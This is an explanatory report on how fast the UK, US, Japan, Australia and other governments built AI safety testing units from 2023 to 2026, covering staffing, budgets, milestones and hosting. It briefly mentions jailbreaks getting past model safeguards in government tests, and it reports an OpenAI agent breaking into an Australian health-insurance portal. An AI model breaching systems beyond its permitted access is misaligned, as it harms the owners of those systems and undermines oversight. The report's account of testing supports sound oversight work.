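# How quickly governments built technical AI safety capacity, 2023 to 2026

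## What technical capacity is and how to time its growth

Technical AI safety capacity is a government's own ability to test advanced AI systems, understand what they can do and advise ministers on them. Between 2023 and 2026 the UK, the US and about ten other governments set up units for this work, many called "AI safety institutes". Their hiring, budgets, tests and reorganisations are a fairly good record of how fast a state can acquire this expertise and how easily it loses it.

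Most of that record comes from two units, one in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the other in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. Both have changed names so often that someone reading the original documents could mistake them for seven organisations. Here, "the UK institute" and "the US center" refer to these units under all their names.

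| Body | Name | From |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Foundation Model Taskforce | 24 April 2023 (announcement) |
| | Frontier AI Taskforce | 7 September 2023 |
| | AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 |
| | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 |
| US center | US AI Safety Institute | 1 November 2023 (announcement) |
| | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 |
| | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | autumn 2026 |

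Ministers reported the September 2023 change in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), and Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, confirmed the current British name in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The Department of Commerce introduced the name CAISI in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The exact date of the name CAISSI is less certain. NIST's general web page on AI, created in 2017 and last revised on 30 September 2026, is now titled *Super intelligence*. In November, Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government had adopted that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

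### Frontier models and how governments test them

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so models drop out of the category as newer ones overtake them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledges that the term is disputed and keeps narrower systems in scope where the potential for harm is high. The institute chose models for testing partly by how much computation went into training them, since more computation tends to bring more capability. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that this method could miss systems that pose a risk.

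An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with, for example, a cyberattack. The UK institute uses four main methods. The cheapest is a question bank. A program puts hundreds of questions to the model, and a second model marks the answers using experts' marking schemes. In an agent task, the model gets software tools and a goal to reach by itself, such as finding a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a computer system. In red-teaming, human experts probe the model for dangerous help or for ways around its safeguards. In an uplift study, testers compare how well people do a task with the model's help to how well they do it with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

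Question banks do not resemble real use, and the institute's staff warn against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, so they test in stages. The automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and the write-up. If the results look worrying, one to two weeks of partly manual testing follow. The most serious cases then get several weeks of expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. A developer may not allow enough time before launch for every stage.

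In autumn 2024 the UK institute and the US center jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, before its public release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the test. Anthropic gave both teams access for a limited period, and they compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models on biology, cybersecurity, software development and the strength of safeguards. It solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, slightly below the best comparison model's 35%, and 36% of the apprentice-level tasks in a separate British set, against 29%. Both teams got past the version of the safeguards they tested, the US team in most cases with publicly known methods. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October. They were published on 19 November, with a warning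 that they were preliminary and that more time and resources could have changed the conclusions.

### Why a government would want its own testers

Conflict of interest is the usual argument for government testing, but it only justifies having an outside auditor, who need not be a civil servant. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its first progress report that without neutral testers, "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". The UK government added that most evaluations took place inside the companies, to no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Both were right, but a non-profit, ARC Evals, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the UK institute took it on as a partner.

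The better argument for using public employees is that some tests require secret information. To judge whether a model would really help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know what currently stops people from making one, and governments keep much of that knowledge to themselves. The UK institute published none of its biology findings from the Claude test. Ministers also need staff who understand the technology in order to write sensible rules for it, which may matter more from day to day.

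*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, collects critics' objections that such units duplicate existing standards bodies, specialise too narrowly, and work too closely with the companies to stay impartial. The first two problems depend on how a unit is designed. The third objection is harder to dismiss, because the early British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, and a unit that needs a developer's goodwill to see its next model has a reason to stay on good terms. The tests also have limits. From the start, the UK institute declined to certify any system as safe or to take responsibility for release decisions.

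### Five components

Technical capacity consists of people, money and computing, access, authority, and output.

"People" means the researchers and engineers who build and run evaluations, not policy or administrative staff. Money pays for their salaries and the computing power used in testing. Access to models varies. A tester may only be able to send questions and read the answers, or may be able to inspect the model's internal workings or test a version from before the developer's final tuning. The article *AI Safety Institutes*, on the OECD's AI policy site, treats these differences as pivotal to how good an evaluation can be.

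Authority is a unit's standing to obtain what others might prefer to withhold and to have its findings count. The EU's AI Office can request information from developers and impose sanctions. The UK institute is not a regulator, and the US center works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

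Output means completed tests, published methods, and advice that reached a decision-maker. The AI Security Institute reported evaluating 16 models in its first year. Output counts as a component of capacity, even though the other four components produce it, because even the unit's own staff can't know whether those four work together until they complete a test.

A unit can have some of these and lack the rest. The UK government committed £100 million in April 2023 and soon afterwards secured a promise of deep access from the leading developers. It also had a prime minister who cared about the subject. But it had almost nobody to carry out tests. When Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the new taskforce, arrived in June, the science ministry employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and only one frontier AI researcher, a doctoral student who had paused his PhD and had three years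 of experience in the field.

### Six milestones

Six dates make it possible to compare units that grew up under different governments.

1. *Announcement*: the day a government first says in public that the unit will exist. For the UK institute this was 24 April 2023, with the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*.
2. *First head in post*: the day someone takes charge. Hogarth's appointment came on 18 June 2023, in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.
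3. *First working technical team*: the point at which several technical staff are building or running evaluations. Governments rarely mark the day, so an outsider has to infer it from progress reports and demonstrations, and the answer will be rough.
4. *First pre-deployment test*: the start of the test, or, where that is secret, the first public word of it. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported on 5 February 2024 that such testing had begun in the UK.
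5. *Multi-year budget*: a commitment of money beyond the current year. The $10 million that Congress provided in 2024 to start the US center, which the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* mentions, was one year's money and does not count.
6. *Statutory basis*: an act of the legislature that creates the unit or gives it duties, powers or money, so that a minister alone cannot abolish it. A draft bill of June 2026 from the House Science Committee (2026) shows what this looks like. It would oblige the Secretary of Commerce to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days of enactment.

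Governments do not always reach the listed milestones in order, and a unit can lose one it has reached. In November 2023, before any pre-deployment test had been publicly reported, the UK government promised to repeat its institute's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute continued to demonstrate a need for the money. Because of that condition, it is debatable whether the promise counts as a multi-year budget. The US center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the center returned to an acting head.

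Announcement dates are the easiest to find but the least reliable. IAPS dates the creation of both the UK institute and the US center to November 2023, and the two governments announced them within a day of each other. But the UK government gave a new name and a permanent footing to an existing organisation, "after four months of building the first team", according to its *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The US Department of Commerce (2023) announced a plan, writing that it "will establish" an institute. Three months later, when the department named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director, its *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* said that the institute "will be established" and, two sentences later, that it "was established". The US institute had no agreements for access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI until August 2024, when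 NIST published *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By then the UK institute had been testing unreleased models for at least six months.

Total headcounts also mislead because they mix the people who can run a test with everyone else. The science ministry is the extreme case, with 1,500 civil servants and one researcher. The UK institute instead added up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. That total rose from 3 years to more than 50 in 11 weeks, to 150 by the end of October 2023 (Hogarth, 2023), and to 168 by the following January.

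Combined years of experience has some merit as a measure, since it gives weight to seniority and excludes policy staff, but it also overstates capacity. One professor with fifteen years of experience adds as much as five engineers with three years each, though the five engineers can do far more testing. The measure also counts part-time staff in full, and the institute's first research director kept his post at Oxford. A dated count of technical staff is a better measure. Hogarth gave one in early February 2024, when he reported 23 technical researchers, which works out to about seven years of experience each. The AI Security Institute now reports over 100 technical staff.

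### Short and long timelines

Build time runs from the decision to create a unit to its first useful work of a given kind. Counting from the public announcement, the UK institute took a little over nine months to reach pre-deployment testing. Whether that is fast enough depends on how one expects AI to develop.

Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy and society about as deeply as the industrial revolution. People with short timelines think it is likely within a few years, while those with long timelines expect it to take decades. Hammond leaned towards short timelines in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, writing for an American think tank in November 2026 that super intelligence had become "an urgent question of national readiness". The British position is more guarded. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*,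 ministers are preparing for the possibility of "rapid transformative impacts".

A unit that takes three years to become useful would have 22 years left to rebuild after bad hiring or the loss of its director if transformative AI is 25 years away, but only one year if it is four years away. A single botched reorganisation could use up that year.

Delay is risky whatever one thinks about transformative AI. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a government announced a testing unit on the day a closed model first showed a dangerous hacking ability, and built the unit as fast as Britain built its own, then at the current gap anyone could download a model with that ability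 before the unit ran its first pre-deployment test.

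## The first year in London and Washington

The American government announced its institute 191 days after the British government announced its taskforce, and Britain reached each milestone much earlier than the United States. Counting from each country's own announcement, Britain was only about ten weeks faster to its first pre-deployment test and no faster to its first published test results.

### London, April to October 2023

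Ministers at first wanted the taskforce mainly to spread the use of AI. In the UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they said the money would go on public-service procurement and on infrastructure for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They expected the first pilots within six months. They mentioned safety mostly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public. The government announced the funding on 24 April, but according to the press release it had already announced the taskforce in March, in a review of foreign and defence policy.

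The purpose changed within weeks. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning from the economic benefits of AI to its risks. He invited them to a safety summit in November and got each of them to agree to let British officials test new models before release. When the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth on 18 June, it made safety research ahead of the summit a key focus of his first months.

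Nitarshan Rajkumar, the science ministry's only frontier AI researcher, did the first hiring with Hogarth in July. Hogarth later recalled a potential recruit who doubted that they would ever hire someone like Geoffrey Irving, who then led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director the following February.

The autumn recruits came from universities, companies and safety non-profits. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped to plan the research programme. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported on 7 September that others had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. In October Hogarth announced that the Taskforce had also recruited Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a large public red-teaming event that year. He wrote in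 the Taskforce's second report that his hardest problem had been persuading leading researchers to join the government, because he could not match what companies paid.

The taskforce also borrowed people, so it could start work before hiring many of its own. Trail of Bits, a security firm, took on research into cyber risks, and two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations. Its advisory board included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency; and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who seven months later took charge of AI safety at the American institute.

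### Both capitals, November 2023 to May 2024

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The taskforce's researchers opened it with ten-minute demonstrations of four kinds of risk: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. These demonstrations are the first firm evidence of a working technical team. Nine companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found that the announcement gave few details. The British government then turned the taskforce into a permanent institute.

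The United States also seems to have timed its announcement to the summit. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in a speech at the US embassy in London, TIME reported. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) gave the institute the job of supporting the department's duties under the order: standards for testing models, methods for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers. It did not name a director.

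NIST held a public workshop on 17 November, but the institute still had no money of its own. On 5 January 2024, 65 days after the announcement, four senators asked their colleagues on the appropriations committee for its first $10 million, according to *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024).

On 5 February 2024 the British institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun pre-deployment testing, and Hogarth planned to reach 50 to 60 researchers by the end of the year. The American institute was still appointing its leaders. On 7 February the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed Elizabeth Kelly as its director. Kelly was a White House economic adviser who had helped to develop the executive order. The chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, came from NIST's own staff, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina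 Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

A month later, Congress included the $10 million in a large spending package, which Biden signed on 9 March, Ripon Advance reported. On 16 April Raimondo named five more leaders, including Christiano as head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Judging by job titles, he and Tabassi were the only leaders of the seven with technical roles.

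In London, meanwhile, growth had slowed, partly because people left. The team's combined years of experience, Hogarth's "core KPI", had risen by about 100 in the seven weeks before the summit but rose by only 18 over the next three months. Two of the four senior researchers Hogarth had announced in the autumn were gone by February. Krueger returned to academic work after six months, and Chowdhury left partly to concentrate on other projects. Hogarth wrote that he had used the time after the summit to focus the team on its core research and engineering.

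By 20 May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). That day it published its first test results, from April tests of models that were already public. Even basic "jailbreaks", tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, worked on them. The institute also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for anyone to use.

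### Washington, May to November 2024

Most of what the American institute finished that summer was written guidance. It published its strategy on 21 May and, on 26 July, draft advice to developers on preventing the deliberate misuse of their models. NIST released three other documents that day, the order's 270-day deadline. Five days later, Kelly said in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the government had met every deadline in the order (*The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). Her institute had recruited from leading safety labs and was building its evaluations with help from a consortium of 280 companies, universities and other organisations. It had not yet tested a model before release, but Kelly expected to begin "in the months ahead".

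The US AI Safety Institute began testing after its August agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, starting with the joint test of Claude. In October, a national-security memorandum from Biden made the institute the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing and required it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days (Center for AI Policy, *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

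The American institute was small. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (CSIS, 2024), by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, put the more established institutes, including the American one, at roughly 20 to 30 staff each, most of them technical. The paper appeared shortly before the institutes' first joint meeting in November 2024. It gave no separate figure for the American institute, whose size at its first anniversary is therefore known only within that range.

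### Days between milestones

The table shows the number of days from each government's own announcement to the six milestones and to three intermediate steps: the first funding, the first research or safety lead, and the first published results.

| Milestone | UK date | UK days | US date | US days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 24 April 2023 | 0 | 1 November 2023 | 0 |
| First money | 24 April 2023 | 0 | 9 March 2024 | 129 |
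| First head in post | 18 June 2023 | 55 | 7 February 2024 | 98 |
| Research or safety lead named | 7 September 2023 | 136 | 16 April 2024 | 167 |
| First working technical team | by 1 November 2023 | at most 191 | by 31 July 2024 | at most 273 |
| First pre-deployment test | by 5 February 2024 | at most 287 | by 22 October 2024 | at most 356 |
| First published test results | 20 May 2024 | 392 | 19 November 2024 | 384 |
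| Multi-year budget | November 2023, with a condition | about 192 | not in the first year | – |
| Statutory basis | not in the first year | – | not in the first year | – |

London ran its first pre-deployment test 260 days before Washington did. It had started 191 days earlier, so it was 69 days faster from start to first test. London gained 43 of those days in the period before each unit's head was appointed. It gained the other 26 between that appointment and the first test, which took 232 days in London and 258 in Washington.

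These figures are less exact than they look. Neither government has said when its first test began, so both test dates are the latest possible. Counting the British unit from its first mention in March 2023 would add several weeks to all its totals and offset much of the 69 days.

Washington named its head of AI safety 69 days after naming its director, while London took 81 days to go from chair to research director. By then, though, London also had a research team. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison from about September 2024, puts the American interval at 74 days because it dates Kelly's appointment as director five days too early.

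### What bought speed in London

Britain's clearest advantage was money. Hogarth could make offers from his first day, whereas Kelly spent her first month with no appropriation for her institute. The difference is partly constitutional. A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually commit funds and get formal approval later, while an American president can order an agency to do something but has to wait for Congress to fund it. The £100 million was also for "safe and reliable foundation models" in general, so ministers could move it from adoption to safety without a new budget.

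Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary, and Sunak was directly involved in the taskforce's work. He obtained the companies' promise of access himself. He released Ollie Ilott, who ran his domestic private office, to become the taskforce's director, and the data science team at Downing Street worked with the taskforce on computing for its researchers. The Treasury still applied the same controls to the taskforce's spending as to the rest of the department's, and the department's top civil servant remained accountable for the money. Sunak's attention gave the taskforce priority within the ordinary rules. The Centre for Future Generations also credited his support for the institute's pace.

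Hogarth had 136 days between his appointment and the summit to produce something to show foreign governments. A fixed deadline is a good way to get borrowed staff and outside partners to finish work, and this one probably explains the rush of arrivals in September and October. It may also explain part of the slump afterwards, since some of those people had agreed to help with the summit and had other jobs to return to.

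The effect of having an outside chair is harder to establish. Hogarth had co-written an annual survey of AI since 2018. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area in the autumn, he wrote that researchers there had been urging their contacts to join the taskforce. This is plausible, and an official with no ties to the field might not have had the same help. But Kelly came from the White House and still recruited Christiano, a researcher as prominent as anyone London had hired by then. Appointing an outsider also created conflicts of interest, and Hogarth had to agree to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

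### What slowed Washington

The US government also had a deadline and met it, but the 270 days set by the executive order applied to guidance documents. On the day of her appointment, Kelly said her first priority would be the tasks the order assigned to NIST. In London, Hogarth first hired researchers who could demonstrate a dangerous capability to an audience, because the first deadline called for them. A government that wants tests early should probably set a deadline for testing.

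NIST, the host agency, was also short of money. In May 2024 its director, Laurie Locascio, told a congressional committee that a reduced budget had forced the agency to freeze hiring and take on fewer students and postdocs (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). It is unclear whether the freeze applied to the new institute, which had its own $10 million by then. That March, the *Washington Post* had reported black mould, repeated blackouts and minimal staffing at NIST's two campuses, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. These conditions may have made it harder for NIST to compete with San Francisco companies for researchers.

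Washington also had to wait for access to the companies' models. American companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would allow outside testing, but more than a year passed before the institute had signed agreements with two of them. It had its director, money and head of safety in place by mid-April 2024, four months before the agreements. London got its promises in May 2023, and officials then spent weeks arguing with the companies over what the promises covered, but hiring went on at the same time.

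### After twelve months

On 24 April 2024, a year after its announcement, the UK institute had between 23 and just over 30 technical researchers. It had staged the summit demonstrations, published a list of the tests it was developing, and tested at least one frontier model before release, as the Chancellor mentioned in that spring's Budget. According to TIME, an early pre-release test of Google's Gemini Ultra found no significant new risks.

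On its first anniversary, 1 November 2024, the US center had perhaps 20 to 30 staff, agreements with two leading developers and one completed pre-deployment test. It also had the draft guidance on misuse, while the British unit had no equivalent in its first year. Neither unit had published a test result by its first anniversary, but both did within the following four weeks.

The British unit was faster at the start, especially in hiring. Its lead in output was small once adjusted for the later American start.

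Washington could copy from London, which counts in London's favour when comparing their first years. Kelly said in the July interview that the US institute had been able to draw on British work, including the evaluation suites that the UK institute had spent its first year building. The US institute also ran its first test jointly with the more experienced British team. Without that help, Washington would very likely have taken longer than 356 days.

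The second adjustment, for funding, favours Washington. CSIS's sources put the British budget at about £50 million ($65 million) a year, while Congress had provided $10 million for the American institute. On that budget, the American institute did well to finish a pre-deployment test in its first year.

Outside observers mostly rated London's institute highest. Some AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with the British because they did the best work, though the centre called this evidence anecdotal. TIME called the UK institute the most advanced programme for evaluating AI risks inside any government, but said it had yet to prove that its tests made any model safer, because it often didn't publish its findings or what the companies had done about them. TIME could confirm pre-release tests of only three of the 16 models counted in Ilott and Leung's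 *Our First Year*.

The Center for AI Policy, which was lobbying Congress to give the American institute a legal basis, credited it with "significant progress in a short period of time" and blamed its limits on a lack of funding. It did not mention how much of that progress came from NIST, the institute's host. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reports that NIST had about 3,400 employees and had been working on AI and its precursors since the 1990s. Several of the documents that Kelly listed in July built on this older work, including an addition to a risk-management framework that NIST had published before the institute existed. The British science ministry had nothing comparable for Hogarth to build on.

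## Choosing where the unit sits: a new body or an existing agency

Hogarth built his team in a ministry with almost no AI expertise and Kelly built hers inside a large scientific agency, but their first years give no clear reason to prefer either arrangement. Later governments copied neither exactly. Most looked for an existing body to host the unit, such as a research institute or a regulator, and a few tried linking laboratories they already had instead.

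### The hosts

The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry, though outsiders often treat it as a standalone body. A directorate is part of a department and has no separate legal existence, and a minister can close or merge it without asking Parliament. The institute looked separate because Sunak gave it an outside chair, its own research leaders and funding, and access to Downing Street. A government can grant any combination of these, so a unit can be more or less standalone.

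The term "new" is just as ambiguous. The Centre for Future Generations counts the American and Japanese institutes among those built from the ground up, although each opened inside an existing agency.

Japan placed its AI Safety Institute in an existing agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that the economy ministry and the Digital Agency jointly supervise. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered the institute's creation in December 2023, and it opened in February 2024. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), the institute's introduction to itself, lists twelve ministries and agencies and five research bodies as participants. The Cabinet Office runs the meeting that sets government policy, and the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, chairs a second committee that steers the work. She also remains an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

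Singapore had little to build because it designated an existing centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its institute in May 2024. The centre had started in 2022 with a grant of S$50 million. South Korea announced its institute at the Seoul AI summit the same month and opened it that November within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory.

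The European Union gave the work to a regulator. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission's directorate for digital policy and exists mainly to apply the EU's AI Act. The Commission added the duties of a safety institute later, when governments were forming an international network of such institutes. The office's first €46.5 million came from existing budgets.

France, India and China mostly coordinate existing organisations. According to CSIS, France's national measurement laboratory, LNE, and its computer science institute, Inria, announced a joint programme in May 2024 to develop tests for general-purpose models. In early 2025 the government launched INESIA, which groups both with the cybersecurity agency and other bodies, but did not make it a separate legal entity. India announced a "hub and spoke" institute in January 2025, with a small centre in government and research done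 by universities and other partners. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit.

Canada and Australia followed the British pattern on much smaller budgets. Canada set aside CA$50 million over five years in its 2024 budget and opened its institute in the federal innovation ministry that November. Much of the research went to outside bodies. In July 2025 Canada joined the UK institute in launching a fund worth about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and in May 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with Australia.

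Australia announced its AI safety institute on 25 November 2025. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefings from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law, describes the institute as a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. The institute has A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. One of its four planned teams will do hands-on testing, and the other three will track risks, advise agencies and handle relations with regulators.

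| Country or bloc | Host | Announced | Opened | Early dated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | science ministry | April 2023 | June 2023 (chair in post) | test results, May 2024 |
| US | NIST | November 2023 | February 2024 (director in post) | draft guidance, July 2024 |
| Japan | IPA, a public agency | December 2023 | February 2024 | annual report, by February 2025 |
| EU | European Commission | January 2024 | May 2024 | draft code of practice, November 2024 |
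| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | May 2024 (centre from 2022) | red-teaming, by September 2024 |
| Canada | innovation ministry | April 2024 | November 2024 | joint research fund, July 2025 |
| South Korea | public research institute | May 2024 | November 2024 | unclear |
| France | several existing bodies | early 2025 | early 2025 | LNE–Inria programme, May 2024 |
| India | government hub with outside partners | January 2025 | unclear | unclear |
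| China | network of existing institutions | February 2025 | February 2025 | unclear |
| Australia | industry ministry | November 2025 | June 2026 | report on AI agents, August 2026 |

Networks are hard to date because their members publish under their own names. The French programme began months before the institute that now includes it.

The best comparison of staff numbers is in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026), a draft plan for strengthening the Japanese institute. It reports that the UK had more than 200 staff in September 2025, about 90 of them specialists, and a target of 300. The US had about 30 in 2024. Japan had 31 in April 2026, but that number includes people who also worked part of their time at IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute.

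### What a unit inherits from its host

The Australian briefings show in unusual detail what happens when a unit becomes an ordinary branch of a ministry. The branch had to follow the public service's established recruitment procedures, and new staff came under its rules on security and conflicts of interest. To buy computer systems for testing, the branch had to comply with the government's digital purchasing rules, its public finance act and its protective security framework. The department warned ministers that these steps would take several months and slow down over the December and January holidays, but it still planned to have in-house testing running by 30 April 2026. The institute became operational on 2 June, about a month after that target, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

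A month is a short delay, and a newer-looking unit probably would not have avoided it. The British taskforce was subject to its department's spending controls, though Sunak helped it get priority.

Moving a unit out of the ministries does not by itself loosen the rules on hiring and pay. In December 2025, a committee of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party asked the government to let the country's AI Safety Institute hire experts on its own authority and pay them more than civil servants. The institute had by then spent almost two years inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), apparently without that freedom.

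#### Technical neighbours

Governments that choose a scientific host usually do so because the unit can borrow people and equipment from the host's laboratories. Japan tested this more thoroughly than any other country. In August 2024, its AI safety institute's five partner bodies, which include the country's main public institutes for computing, communications and industrial science, signed an agreement to work with it.

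The results disappointed the government. Japan's Cabinet Office concluded that the research bodies knew a good deal about AI safety but that the institute had not managed to direct them. The institute instead used whatever they happened to produce. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and the institute shared it with other countries under its own name. The institute also paid NEC and other companies to develop a tool for detecting harmful output, which it then published under its own name. According to the Cabinet Office, the institute could not build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself, and had produced only guides for businesses.

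This verdict is harsh, and the officials who gave it were arguing for more money. The institute had also led part of the international network's joint testing. But the problem is believable. A public laboratory has its own projects and funders, so it will help a small unit next door when the work suits it. To get a specific test done by a deadline, the unit needs its own engineers or the money to commission the work.

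Australia's AI Safety Institute also relies on other organisations. It lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency, as technical partners. The institute's first publication, on the risks that arise when AI agents from different organisations interact, came from a study the department had commissioned from the Gradient Institute, an outside research organisation (GovTech Review, *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, August 2026). Unlike Japan's institute at the same age, it also has its own testing team.

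#### Independence

A tester can be independent of ministers, of AI companies, or of officials who promote AI, and the choice of host affects which kind of independence it has. A university centre is furthest from ministers, while a regulator depends least on companies' goodwill. A tester in a ministry for industry or technology works alongside officials whose job is to increase the use of AI.

That last conflict can also arise from the unit's own mission. The Japanese Cabinet Office calls the institute a neutral third party, but the purpose it drafted for the institute in April 2026 is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. That purpose might make it awkward for the institute to publish a finding that discourages people from using a product. The director's second job raises the same question on a smaller scale, since large insurers buy AI systems. The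 Centre for Future Generations sees a similar tension in the EU and Singapore, where the host bodies also have to promote innovation.

Putting testers inside a regulator has a different drawback: companies may volunteer less information. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, point out that the EU's arrangement links technical evaluation directly to enforcement. A worrying result can therefore lead straight to action, but a company that shows such a tester an unfinished model has to assume that anything it reveals could end in a fine.

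In November 2026 Australia announced an arrangement that might avoid this. An OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health insurance statistics in June, and the company did not inform the government until September. The Associated Press reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (ABC News, 2026) that a new regulator would enforce mandatory standards for frontier AI companies. The institute would stay in the industry department and assess the models. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks. That would give the testers some leverage without making them the enforcers. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the people to do the assessments would come from. A branch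 with about A$7.5 million a year may have trouble finding them.

No regulator backs the UK institute. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew.

#### Ministers and abolition

Test results are of little use if they go no higher than a middle manager, and a branch of a ministry can be badly placed to get them further. The Australian department planned to recruit the institute's head at the first band of the senior executive service, the lowest of its three senior grades, to work under the head of a division. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the government created another body on 15 July 2026, six weeks after the institute opened, to coordinate AI policy and design the new standards. That body is in the prime minister's own department, so the people who test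 models work in a different department from the officials closest to the prime minister.

Britain recently repaired the AI Security Institute's connection to the centre of government by giving one person two jobs. In September, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, a separate body from the 2023 taskforce that became the institute. This costs almost nothing and needs no reorganisation, but it depends on Leung staying in both posts.

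Twelve ministries and agencies take part in Japan's institute, but the party committee still had to ask for steady funding. It wanted the Cabinet Office, which leads on AI policy, to jointly supervise the institute's work and share the cost with the economy ministry. The Cabinet Office noted that joint supervision would require a change in the law.

Because legislation fixes who supervises IPA, ministers cannot easily break it up, but they also cannot quickly correct a poor arrangement. They can do both more easily with a directorate or a branch. The Australian institute, for example, has no statutory powers, and a minister could merge it into another branch with little more than a new organisation chart. Singapore's centre is probably somewhere in between, since the government could withdraw the designation and the money but the university would still employ the researchers. A network without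 a legal form has little to abolish, but its members can simply stop taking part.

### Whether new units start faster

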